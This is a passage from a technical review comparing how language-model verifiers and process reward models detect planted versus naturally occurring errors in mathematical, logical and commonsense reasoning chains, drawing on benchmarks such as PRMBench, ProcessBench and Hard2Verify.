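A somewhat closer comparison is possible for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which also served as the judge in the final version of the evaluation. There, a program recomputed the arithmetic in each solution, and MiMo then read every step that the program had not flagged. Behind correct answers, the program and MiMo together found 36% of the wrong steps that experts had marked, or about 64 of the 178. MiMo flagged 15 steps, of which 7 were really wrong. The program must then have found about 57 and left about 121 for MiMo, which caught roughly 6% of them. (These counts are estimates from rounded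 figures.)

So the same judge, MiMo, with the same prompt, caught about 6% of the natural errors left to it and at most about a third of the planted conceptual errors. But this still compares natural calculation slips with planted misstatements of rules. A program had also already failed to detect the slips left to MiMo, and MiMo had to look for them among all the remaining steps of a solution, whereas the planted test apparently pointed it to a single step. The 60 planted digit slips would be a better match for the natural errors, but the figure of a third excludes them.

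Misstated rules are not easy to find even when they are planted, since the judge misses two thirds of them despite having the reference solution. The comparison suggests that a verifier can score decently on one kind of planted defect and still miss nearly all the natural errors of another kind.

Gull and colleagues also planted defects for human readers. The engineering problems come from 150 templates, programs that generate a problem and its solution, and experts had to approve each template. In each of five branches of engineering, three experts read 30 real templates mixed with four that contained planted defects. Every expert rejected all four. Yet it took six rounds of review before all the real templates had unanimous approval. In the first round, a majority of experts rejected 15 templates that a panel of three language models had passed. The perfect score on planted defects is good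 evidence that the experts were paying attention, but much weaker evidence that they would find every fault the template writers made by accident, since nobody knows how many of those there were.

### Corrupted and self-written chains in logic and commonsense

The most direct comparison comes from outside mathematics. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on two sets of questions. ProntoQA consists of logic puzzles about invented categories, with premises such as "every yumpus is an impus". CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as which meal usually contains carrots and leafy vegetables.

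The study planted errors by negating each statement in a correct reasoning chain with probability one half. The correct chains in ProntoQA came from the program that generates the puzzles, and those in CommonsenseQA came from GPT-4.1, which had the right answer. For the natural errors, Qwen3-4B wrote chains for both sets of questions, and GPT-4.1 labelled the steps. Each score in the comparison is an average over 1,000 chains.

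Kim and colleagues compared two main ways of getting labels out of a small model. The baseline is an ordinary prompt with five worked examples that asks for a true-or-false label for every step. Their own method, Veracity Search, never asks the model for a verdict. It looks for the list of labels $v$ that maximises

$$R(v) = P(v, y^* \mid x, z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is the chain of steps, $y^*$ is the correct answer and $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. The idea is that the model will find the correct answer more likely after a list of labels that marks the false steps as false. The search starts from a reasonable guess and flips one randomly chosen label at a time, which gives a new list $v'$. It keeps the flip with probability

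$$\min\left\{1, \left[\frac{R(v')}{R(v)}\right]^{\beta}\right\},$$

so it always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse. As $\beta$ grows during the search, changes for the worse become less likely to survive. The main experiments use 200 such attempts per chain.

Both methods need the correct answer, so neither could verify a proposed solution to an unsolved problem. The measure is the share of steps labelled correctly, which Kim and colleagues call Hamming similarity. The table's scores for corrupted chains are for Qwen3-4B. The scores for self-written chains are probably for the same model, which would make those errors on-policy.

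| Questions | Method | Corrupted chains | Self-written chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | Prompt | 0.590 | 0.74 |
| ProntoQA | Veracity Search | 0.910 | 0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | Prompt | 0.517 | 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | Veracity Search | 0.935 or 0.860 | 0.86 |

The prompted model does better on natural errors in both sets of questions, by 0.15 in ProntoQA and 0.07 in CommonsenseQA. Veracity Search does equally well on both kinds of error in ProntoQA. In CommonsenseQA, it has two reported figures for planted errors, 0.935 in the main results and 0.860 in a later comparison between two versions of the search, for what seems to be the same setup. It does 0.075 worse on natural errors if one uses the first figure, and equally well on both kinds if one uses the second.

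The higher scores for the prompted model may have little to do with the errors themselves, because Hamming similarity depends on how many steps are wrong. Suppose a verifier flags a share $a$ of the wrong steps and accepts a share $b$ of the correct ones. If a share $p$ of all steps is wrong, its score is

$$pa + (1 - p)b.$$

A lenient verifier might have $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.98$ (invented numbers). On the corrupted chains, where about half of the steps are wrong, it would score 0.59. If only 30% of the steps in the self-written chains were wrong, it would score about 0.75 there, despite being no better at finding errors. These two scores happen to be close to the ProntoQA scores in the table.

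Some evidence suggests that leniency isn't the whole explanation. The prompted model's rate of labeling every step in a self-written chain correctly rounds to 0.00 on both sets of questions, compared with 0.50 and 0.59 for Veracity Search. A lenient verifier would fairly often label every step of a flawless chain correctly, so either flawless chains were rare or the prompted model kept marking correct steps in them as wrong. Separate accuracy rates for correct and wrong steps would settle the question.

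The corrupted chains are also artificial. Some of the negated statements in the published examples are ordinary sentences, such as "Max is not a vumpus", but others start with "Not true:" or "Incorrect:". A verifier could flag these from the opening words alone. The prompted Qwen3-4B evidently didn't, since it scored 0.517 on corrupted CommonsenseQA chains, barely better than guessing.

The labels on the self-written chains have a different weakness because they come from GPT-4.1 rather than people. If GPT-4.1 misses the same subtle errors as the verifier, the verifier's misses will be counted as correct. This would inflate the natural scores, especially for subtle errors, which matter most in a comparison like this one.

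Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments helps show how large a difference must be to be worth explaining. They planted errors in the first half of ProntoQA chains, in the second half or throughout. With Qwen3-8B and 100 puzzles per placement, the prompted model scored 0.857 for errors in the first half, 0.684 for errors in the second half and 0.678 for errors throughout. Moving the planted errors changed its score by up to 0.18, slightly more than the difference between planted and natural errors for Qwen3-4B. Veracity Search's scores varied much less, from 0.947 to 0.983.

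The study's results on planted and natural errors differ most clearly when the labels are used to correct reasoning chains. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on the output of Veracity Search to predict the labels without being given the correct answer. In ProntoQA, they then negated every step that a fine-tuned model marked as false and had the original model answer the puzzle from the repaired chain. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points on corrupted chains, but by only 1.8 points, from 71.2% to 73.0%, on chains that Qwen3-4B had written itself.

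The repair method surely explains part of the difference, because negating a planted negation restores the original sentence, but negating a natural error need not make it true. The self-written chains also had less damage to repair, since they usually led to the right answer anyway. A verifier can therefore label planted and natural errors about equally well and still be much more useful on the planted ones.

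Kim and colleagues tested verifiers on mathematics only with planted errors. They changed numbers in correct GSM8K solutions until half of the steps were wrong, and left the remaining steps as they were. In a problem about selling eggs, the corrupted solution has 10 eggs left after one step and 9 after the next, and the 9 counts as correct because it matches the original. Veracity Search with Qwen3-4B scored 0.711 on these solutions, far below its scores on logic and commonsense. Kim and colleagues report no score for GSM8K solutions that a model got wrong by itself, and the ProntoQA results are a poor guide to what that score would be.

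### Which results show a gap?

FG-PRM provides the only comparison in which both the planted and the natural errors are in mathematics, and any gap between them could be due to chance. In ProntoQA, any gap for Veracity Search could also be due to chance, while the prompted model scores higher on natural errors, possibly because fewer steps are wrong. In CommonsenseQA, the prompted model again scores higher on natural errors, while Veracity Search scores lower on them or the same. *ENGTRACE* is the only study in which verifiers catch a clearly larger share of planted errors than of natural ones, but its planted and natural errors are of different kinds.

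These studies provide little support for the common suspicion that natural errors are harder to find, but they aren't much evidence against it either, at least for mathematics. The FG-PRM result comes from tests of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a set of small PRMs, with 50 natural solutions for each type of error, and the verifiers had to identify an error's type as well as its location. A moderate gap in how often current verifiers locate the first wrong step could easily exist without showing up in any of these studies.

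## Why might a verifier treat a planted error differently from a natural one?

A verifier could score differently on planted and natural errors for several reasons, not all of which make planted errors easier to detect. The wording of an edited step may reveal the edit, or the step may be inconsistent with the rest of the solution. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in kind or in where they occur in the solution. A natural error may be one that the verifier would have made itself.

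### Wording that gives the error away

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried prompting language models to insert realistic errors into solutions. In these early experiments, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made mistakes that looked implausible. Wu and colleagues give no counts, and they think well-chosen examples in the prompt might solve the problem.

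PRMBench has similar cases. One step begins with "Incorrectly substitute". Another, an overconfident claim that turns \$1,250 into \$12,500, opens with "Actually, after a closer look" and ends with "I must have miscalculated earlier". A verifier could learn to distrust such phrases without checking the multiplication.

One published item suggests that verifiers react to wording. The altered solution about the product of cosines ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value" of the answer. GPT-4o labeled this remark correct. Song and colleagues print each step's scores from four verifiers, and all four scored the remark lower than the step that wrongly replaces $\sin\frac{\pi}{4}$ with 1. Gemini 2.0's reasoning model gave the false step the highest possible score and the remark the lowest. This is only one item, though, and the verifiers may have scored the remark low because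 the solution never properly derives its answer.

The 14 PRMs in Song and colleagues' study average 64.2 on overconfident errors, compared with 56.3 to 61.5 on the other three soundness categories. The confident tone may make these errors easier to detect. Their position could also explain the higher score, because overconfident errors come later than any others in PRMBench and PRMs do better on late errors. Testing the PRMs on the same errors rewritten in neutral words would separate the two explanations.

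### Steps that contradict each other

An edit to one step can leave a mismatch with the next, as when a planted 218 is followed by a step that still uses the original 208. Critics can use this clue more easily than PRMs because they read the whole solution before answering. A typical PRM is built on a language model that reads from left to right, so its score for a step depends only on the text up to that point. If it scores the step with 218 as correct, the mismatch can lower only the next step's score, and the PRM then flags the wrong step.

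PRMBench's step-consistency category shows how much some critics benefit from contradictions. Its planted errors contradict another step, an earlier one in the published example. Song and colleagues also built PRMBENCH-STEM, a companion benchmark that plants errors the same way in other sciences. The table gives PRMScores for the critic Qwen2.5-Math-72B, with the other three soundness categories averaged.

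| Subject | Errors that contradict another step | Other soundness errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 57.6 |
| Biology | 56.1 | 42.2 |
| Chemistry | 61.7 | 41.6 |
| Physics | 64.5 | 44.3 |

A gap of 14 to 20 points in four subjects is unlikely to be chance, but the pattern is not general. GPT-4o and o1-mini do slightly worse on contradictions than on the other soundness errors, and so do the PRMs on average. Perhaps the stronger critics check the mathematics directly and need the clue less. If so, contradictions would mostly inflate the scores of critics that are weak at mathematics.

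Natural errors tend to leave fewer contradictions than planted ones because the generator goes on to reason from its own mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) classified the causes of wrong steps in solutions by MetaMath-Mistral, a small model trained for mathematics, and found that the most common was a mistake in an earlier step.

PRMBench solutions have an average of 6.6 steps from the first wrong step to the end, inclusive, but only about 2.2 of them are labeled wrong. Either GPT-4o often left the later steps intact, or it often didn't label the steps that rest on the error.

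### A different mix of errors

Song and colleagues planted eight kinds of error in nearly equal numbers, but models make some kinds of error more often than others. Gao and colleagues counted about as many errors from faulty logic as from faulty calculation on GSM8K, and far more from faulty logic on MATH.

These counts are rough, especially for MATH. The step labels came from Monte Carlo estimation, and GPT-4 determined the causes of the errors. On a test set of 500 solutions, GPT-4 judged 85.1% of GSM8K steps correctly without help, but only 59.7% of MATH steps, so Gao and colleagues told it which steps were wrong and had it explain why. When a Monte Carlo label marked a correct step as wrong, GPT-4 had to explain an error that didn't exist. The generator is also an old, small model, and current models may make a different mix of errors.

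The mix affects the catch rate even if planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find. If a share $p_t$ of the errors is of type $t$, and the verifier catches a share $c_t$ of them, its overall catch rate is

$$C = \sum_t p_t c_t.$$

Suppose a verifier catches 80% of calculation errors and 40% of logical ones (invented numbers). It would catch 60% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 50% in a test where three quarters are logical.

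PRMBench's results show that the mix can matter much more than this. GPT-4o recognises the first wrong step as wrong in 64.4% of the altered solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 48.5%. In the redundancy category, GPT-4o does so in 77.1% and the PRM in 6.2%, and for circular reasoning the rates are 80.6% and 33.5%. Without these two categories, both verifiers would be close to 59%, so nearly all of GPT-4o's 16-point lead comes from these categories, in which the steps labelled wrong are often true.

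Part of the reason is that Song and colleagues' prompt told critics to rate each step for redundancy as well as validity, while the PRM had no such instructions. On a test limited to real mathematical errors, the critics and the PRM would look about equally good at recognising the first error.

Some natural errors are also hard to imitate by changing a step because they are omissions. Pandit and colleagues examined where ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, disagreed with human annotators on olympiad-level problems, and found that it kept accepting claims that were only partially justified. It passed a proof that treats an equality at one point as a polynomial identity, and another that overlooks a case. A tester could plant such an omission by deleting a case from a complete proof, but not by changing digits or operators.

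ProcessBench's labels don't include error types, because Zheng and colleagues considered deliberate categorisation intractable. To correct the comparison with ProcessBench by reweighting its errors by type, someone would first have to classify the 2,221 first errors, and annotators would probably disagree about many of them.

### Early and late errors

First errors come later in PRMBench than in the natural-error benchmarks. Step numbers in the table start at 1 for every benchmark, although ProcessBench itself starts at 0. The ProcessBench lengths are for flawed solutions only.

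| Benchmark | Average steps | Where errors occur |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 13.4 | First error at step 7.8 on average |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 5.3 | Many first errors in steps 1 to 4 |
| ProcessBench, MATH | 6.8 | Many first errors in steps 1 to 4 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 8.9 | Many first errors in steps 2 to 6 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 8.6 | Many first errors in steps 2 to 6 |
| Hard2Verify | 9.3 | Wrong steps mostly in the middle |

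The PRMBench average is slightly misleading. Song and colleagues report that step 5 is the most common error position in every category, so some much later errors must raise the average. The Hard2Verify entry covers all wrong steps, including those that are wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake. If flawed solutions are of typical length and each has about five wrong steps, the first wrong step must come at around step 5 or earlier on average.

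A late error is harder to locate in one respect, because the verifier first has to accept every correct step before it. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of correct steps, independently of one another, and recognises a share $d$ of wrong ones, its catch rate for a first error at step $k$ is

$$C_k = (1 - f)^{k-1} d.$$

With $f = 0.05$ and $d = 0.8$, the verifier would catch 72% of errors at step 3 but only 56% at step 8. Late planted errors would therefore look harder to detect than early natural ones on a test scored by catch rate.

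The PRMs' better performance on late errors in PRMBench suggests the opposite. But that result counts each wrong step separately, so an earlier false alarm doesn't lower the score on a later error, and some of the late steps follow from a mistake already in the PRM's input. When Kim and colleagues varied the position of planted errors in logic puzzles, their prompted model did better on errors in the first half. Position affects scores, but the direction of the effect depends on the verifier and the measure. Position is also the easiest difference to remove, since a tester can plant errors where natural ones occur.

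### Mistakes that the verifier would make too

If the verifier has the same misconception as the generator, it will tend to accept the generator's natural errors. A planted error, made by editing a correct step, need not match any misconception.

Filtering can widen this difference. SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH kept only items in which Gemini 2.5 Pro detected an error, which removed any errors that Gemini missed. ProcessBench used human experts to identify errors and had no comparable filter.

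Wu and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model can learn to notice planted mistakes and still do badly on the kind it makes itself. They wanted to teach small language models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A model trained only on perfect driving drifted out of its lane, and its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back.

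Wu and colleagues trained language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudokus. They trained one version of each model only on correct step-by-step solutions and a second on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each injected error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the training objective, so the second version learned to react to errors but not to make them.

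Wu and colleagues used a program to inject the errors. For multiplication, they read the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions and wrote rules to imitate them. Half of the errors injected into additions involved a wrongly added or dropped carry, and the rest changed digits or shifted the result by a small amount. In Sudoku, the solutions used only forced moves, which fill a cell that has one possible number left. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, and half were unforced moves.

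They then checked how well the injector imitated natural errors in multiplication. They took 100 flawed solutions from each model trained on correct solutions, cut each one off just before its first wrong step, and sampled 10,000 injected errors at that point. The exact natural error appeared among the samples in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. In 70% of Qwen2.5's cases, it made up more than 15% of the samples.

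The recognition test gave the second version of a model a solution that stopped right after its first wrong step. That step was either planted by the injector or made naturally by the version trained only on correct solutions, which was nearly identical to the version being tested. A model counted as recognising the error if its next step announced a mistake.

| Model and task | Natural errors reproduced by the injector | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
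|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 95.3% | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 99.0% | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Not measured | 94% | 8% |

Models were worse at correcting natural errors than injected ones, even where they still recognized natural errors fairly well. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. The extra training also improved final-answer accuracy only a little, by less than five percentage points in multiplication and by about ten in Sudoku for two of the three models.

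Recognition fell most in Sudoku, from 94% of planted errors to 8% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how well the injector covered natural errors there, but a different balance between invalid and unforced moves can't explain the fall. The injector made equal numbers of each, so Qwen2.5 must have recognised roughly 88% or more of each kind to reach 94% overall. Its natural errors must have been harder for some other reason.

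### How an injector can cover every error and still miss the point

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context, meaning that a model makes particular errors in particular places. The failure could therefore happen even if the planted errors included every type of natural error.

Suppose every solution contains ten additions. The model always gets nine of them right, but on the other, $4867 + 5138$, it always drops the last carry and writes 9,005 instead of 10,005. The injector picks one of the ten additions at random and changes its result. When it picks $4867 + 5138$, it writes 9,005 half the time and another wrong number otherwise.

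Anyone who samples the injector at the hard addition will see 9,005 in about half of the samples, so it covers the model's only natural error. Now suppose the model learns to check each addition by redoing it. It catches all the errors injected into the nine easy additions. At the hard one, it gets 9,005 again, so it accepts an injected 9,005 and rejects any other wrong number:

$$\text{injected errors caught} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%, \qquad \text{natural errors caught} = 0\%.$$

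The coverage check misses the problem because it samples the injector only at places where the model went wrong. It shows that the injector can produce the right errors there, but not how rarely the injector picks those places. The model is trained mostly on errors in steps that it could have done correctly.

Qwen2.5 repeated its wrong steps, which fits this account. But the model recognised 78% of its sibling's multiplication errors and corrected only 40%, so it often detected a wrong step without being able to produce the right one. It must therefore do more than redo the step, though Wu and colleagues don't establish the mechanism.

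The result may not carry over to the verifiers in PRMBench or ProcessBench. The experiment used toy tasks and models that are tiny by current standards, and each model was continuing a solution in its sibling's style, not reviewing a finished one. An independent verifier may not share the generator's weaknesses, and a stronger one may check a step by a different method. QwQ-32B-Preview, for instance, belongs to the same Qwen family as the generator of the $\cos 568^\circ$ solution, but it exposed the natural error in that solution by testing the false identity at 30°.

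### Do verifiers overlook errors from their own family?

In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged wrong steps less often in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini may be prone to overlooking its own mistakes, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors may just be harder to detect.

Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It may be more lenient with its own work because the style of argument is familiar, or because it applies the same standard for what needs justifying when it writes and when it checks. The same leniency would make it miss more of its own errors, but these figures cover only correct steps, so they don't show that it does.

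Pandit and colleagues also found that, on all but a few problems, all three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison is a weak test, because if 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a verifier that accepts every step also judges 60% of them correctly. To do better, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

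Verifiers can also repeatedly miss the same errors in solutions they didn't write. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B, which wrote none of the Hard2Verify solutions, at low reasoning effort and took majority votes over 4 to 16 runs. Voting barely changed its score, though it should have cancelled out many of the mistakes if they were random. Letting the model reason for longer raised its F1 over all steps from 59.7 to 70.9, so many of its mistakes came from checking too little.

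GPT-4o had no visible advantage in finding errors it had planted itself, at least over a model of similar ability. It planted nearly all the errors in PRMBench and recognised the first wrong step in 64.4% of cases, compared with 64.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models also accepted almost the same share of correct steps (82.9% and 82.3%).

ProcessBench could better test for shared misconceptions. Qwen models wrote 1,480 of its 2,221 flawed solutions and Llama models wrote the other 741, and both families also supplied many of the critics. The published scores don't separate the generators, but doing so would need no new labels because the dataset lists which model wrote each solution. If Qwen critics did relatively worse on Qwen solutions, and Llama critics on Llama solutions, the difficulty of the errors alone couldn't explain the pattern.

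## Does training on planted errors help a verifier find natural ones?

Training a PRM on planted errors is another way to test whether they resemble natural ones. If the two kinds are alike in the ways that matter, the training should make the PRM better at locating natural errors and raise its ProcessBench score. This avoids some of the problems with comparing benchmarks, because the PRM is scored on the same benchmark before and after training.

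Earlier results are mixed. FG-PRM learned from planted errors and did about as well on ChatGPT's natural errors as on planted ones. Wu and colleagues' small models learned to recognise planted errors but missed many natural ones. Two studies from 2026 trained PRMs on constructed errors and tested them on ProcessBench.

### Errors built from logical rules

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) plants errors in logic puzzles. A program builds a chain of deductions from rules such as "if A, then B", and a symbolic prover confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The program then picks a step, introduces an error suited to the rule used there, and recomputes the later steps from the false conclusion. A language model turns the result into ordinary sentences.

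In one example, exactly one of two statements about a character called London is true: London grew up far from the coast, or London learned to navigate by sound. The first is false, so the second must be true. The altered solution treats "exactly one" as "both or neither" and concludes that the second is also false.

For most types of error, the program also discards the item if the prover finds that the new conclusion follows from the earlier steps. This would catch an edit like changing the cosine period from 360° to 720°, which leaves the step true.

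The training set has 20,000 items with 11 types of error. About 54% of the items confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one". Another 21% have a faulty structure, such as a rule used backwards, a circular argument or a needlessly repeated step. None of the types is an arithmetic or algebra mistake, so the training data is very different from ProcessBench.

The table shows the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B on ProcessBench before and after training. The last row is a calculated baseline for a program that returns −1 a quarter of the time and otherwise picks a step at random.

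| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 items | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 items | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Random guessing | 18 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 15 |

Most of the rise from 4.1 to 19.2 could come from a better balance between accepting and rejecting solutions. The untrained model does worse than random guessing, probably because it gives nearly every solution the same kind of verdict. Separate catch and acceptance rates would show whether better balance explains the rise, but Chi and Wang report only the F1. The trained PRM beats random guessing on every part by about 3 to 6 points, so some of what it learned from the puzzles seems to help with mathematics.

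Chi and Wang compared their data with other training data only on logic problems, not on ProcessBench. Each PRM chose one of eight solutions written by the base model. Averaged over seven sets of problems, the Llama PRM trained on their data chose a correct answer 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 61.5% and 61.0%. The flawed solutions contain natural errors, but a PRM can choose well without locating any of them.

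It is also unclear whether the Llama PRM beats a simple majority vote among the eight answers. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for the vote, but the seven scores they list average 60.9%.

### Wrong moves in planning problems

Pisano and Navigli generated their training data from planning problems, which specify a starting position, a goal and the allowed actions. Their 11 kinds of problem include stacking blocks, moving cars by ferry and the Tower of Hanoi. At each position, a program tries several random actions, some of them illegal, and labels each one. It then takes the best action and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The bad steps resemble planted errors because a program creates them and can identify exactly what is wrong with each, though they aren't edits to a finished solution.

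The labels come from a planner, a program that finds an optimal sequence of actions from any position:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The action is impossible | Loading a second car onto a ferry that holds one |
| 0.25 | The goal becomes unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck |
| 0.5 | The best plan now has to return to an earlier position | Sailing away from a car that the ferry must collect |
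| 0.75 | The action is legal but not part of any best plan | Taking a longer route |
| 1 | The action is part of a best plan | Loading the right car |

Only the label 0 clearly marks an error in the ProcessBench sense. The other labels grade how useful a legal action is. Pisano and Navigli criticise Monte Carlo labels for measuring usefulness instead of correctness, and their own labels partly do the same, although theirs are exact.

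The full dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems. Since the steps follow templates and read unnaturally, Pisano and Navigli mainly used them to supplement other data. The table gives the average ProcessBench F1 and the PRMScore with and without planning data. The PRMBench comparison excludes PRMs trained on PRM800K.

| Base model | Other training data | ProcessBench, without | ProcessBench, with | PRMBench, without | PRMBench, with |
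|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM800K | 46.9 | 49.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Its original training | 73.5 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | – | 18.4 | – | 61.4 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average relative improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench. Most of this comes from the Math-Shepherd PRM, which improved by 45%. None of the others improved by much more than 5%.

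The two PRMs trained on PRM800K improved on the easier parts, gaining 6.9 and 10.3 points on GSM8K and a little over 3 points each on MATH. On the olympiad parts, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.3. The gains on GSM8K look real, because the Qwen PRM's catch rate there rose from 58.0% to 67.6% while its acceptance rate stayed at about 90%.

The Math-Shepherd PRM's larger gain may come partly from the model becoming stricter. Averaged over the four parts, its catch rate rose from 20.8% to 31.4%, but its acceptance rate fell from 96.6% to 85.9%. Changing the threshold might have produced some of the same gain without any planning data.

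Adding the planning data also doubled the size of the training set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning problems from the effect of more data. A run with the same amount of extra data from another source would help separate the two.

The gains extend to MR-Ben, which has natural errors in several subjects. The Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K improved from 30.9 to 36.8 there, and the Math-Shepherd PRM from 8.2 to 22.5. Pisano and Navigli also read 100 cases and found that planning data helped PRMs detect when a solution sets up the problem wrongly. In one case, a solution to a counting problem considers only arrangements that keep items of each type together, although the problem allows types to be mixed. They suggest that learning to judge whether an action's preconditions hold also trains PRMs to check assumptions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

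### How does training on natural errors compare?

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K and got an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-7B. This comparison doesn't show whether planted errors help, because both training sets contain natural errors. Researchers often call Math-Shepherd's data synthetic, but a model made its errors while trying to solve problems, and only the labels are automatic. The two verifiers differ in how their training data was labeled and in their base models.

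Pisano and Navigli trained the same model in the same way on each dataset and found an even larger gap, 60.6 to 30.4, which largely rules out the base model as the explanation. The gap depends heavily on difficulty. The two PRMs score similarly on GSM8K, at 70.4 and 67.4, but on Omni-MATH they score 53.2 and 7.6. There, the Math-Shepherd PRM finds only 4.0% of the errors while accepting 96.7% of the correct solutions.

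Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why Monte Carlo labels might work badly. The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps written by other models. False steps can also get good labels, because solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite the error. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to accept too many steps, as happened on Omni-MATH. But the datasets also differ in their problems and generators, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

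Better automatic labels can close much of the gap. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the noise in Monte Carlo labels and made training less sensitive to the noise that remained, which raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check each step several times and used the consensus as the label. The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 67.5 without reference answers, slightly above the 66.4 achieved with them.

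Some label noise does little harm. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a PRM trained on labels for whole solutions. Replacing 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct lowered its F1 only from 64.3 to 62.0. If noise in step labels has a similar effect, Monte Carlo labels must be much noisier than this, or wrong more systematically, to cause a 30-point drop.

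Another way to improve on step labels is to add solutions for which only the final result is known. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained Qwen3-4B on a fifth of PRM800K together with solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect overall. Their method, RSP, estimates two probabilities for each step $t$: the probability $\alpha_t$ that it breaks a valid argument, and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability $p_t$ that the argument is valid after the step is then

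$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

In one example, a solution simplifies $7/\sqrt{75}$ and at step 4 claims to cancel a common factor of 7 that doesn't exist. The PRM gives this step a break probability of 0.600, and $p_t$ falls from 0.987 to 0.399. The next step is sound and has a repair probability of 0.682, so $p_t$ recovers to 0.802. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM marks step 4 as the error. Because the final $p_t$ depends on every earlier step, the PRM can also learn about individual steps from a label on the whole solution.

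| Training | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM, step labels only | 56.6 |
| RSP, step labels only | 58.3 |
| RSP, whole-solution labels only | 56.2 |
| RSP, both | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for comparison | 70.5 |

The full method scores 9.2 points higher than an ordinary process reward model (PRM) without using any planted errors. Planning data added only 2.3 points to the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, but that PRM was trained on the full dataset, so it may have had less room to improve.

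PRM800K includes many problems from the MATH test set, which ProcessBench also draws on. Zheng and colleagues removed the overlap before training, as did Pisano and Navigli. Gan and colleagues describe holding out a different set of 500 MATH problems, but don't mention holding out those in ProcessBench. Any remaining overlap may have raised their MATH scores, although RSP's gains on the olympiad parts are also large, at 12.4 and 9.2 points.

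### A better verifier does not validate the test

When training on planted errors improves a verifier's ProcessBench score, something useful has carried over, but not necessarily because the planted errors resemble natural ones. Logic puzzles and ferry problems probably both helped a little, though they contain few mistakes that an algebra student would make. The PRM may have learned to check assumptions, or it may only have learned to mark steps as wrong more often.

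When planted errors are used for testing rather than training, verifiers that do better on them should also do better on natural errors. Pisano and Navigli's results include a clear exception. The PRM trained only on planning data beats the Math-Shepherd PRM by 61.4 to 54.0 on PRMBench, which has planted errors, but loses to it by 30.4 to 18.4 on ProcessBench, which has natural ones.

The two PRMs have almost the same average catch rate on ProcessBench, about 21%. But the planning PRM accepts only 24% of the correct solutions, while the Math-Shepherd PRM accepts 97%. This weakness barely affects the planning PRM's score on PRMBench because PRMScore counts steps separately. The planning PRM accepts 81.4% of the correct steps there, but at that rate it would accept only about 24% of correct seven-step solutions.

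The planning PRM also does unusually well on PRMBench's redundancy category, scoring 59.1 to the Math-Shepherd PRM's 46.7, probably because the planning PRM's training data gives lower labels to legal moves that waste time. On ProcessBench, marking down redundant steps would cause false alarms.

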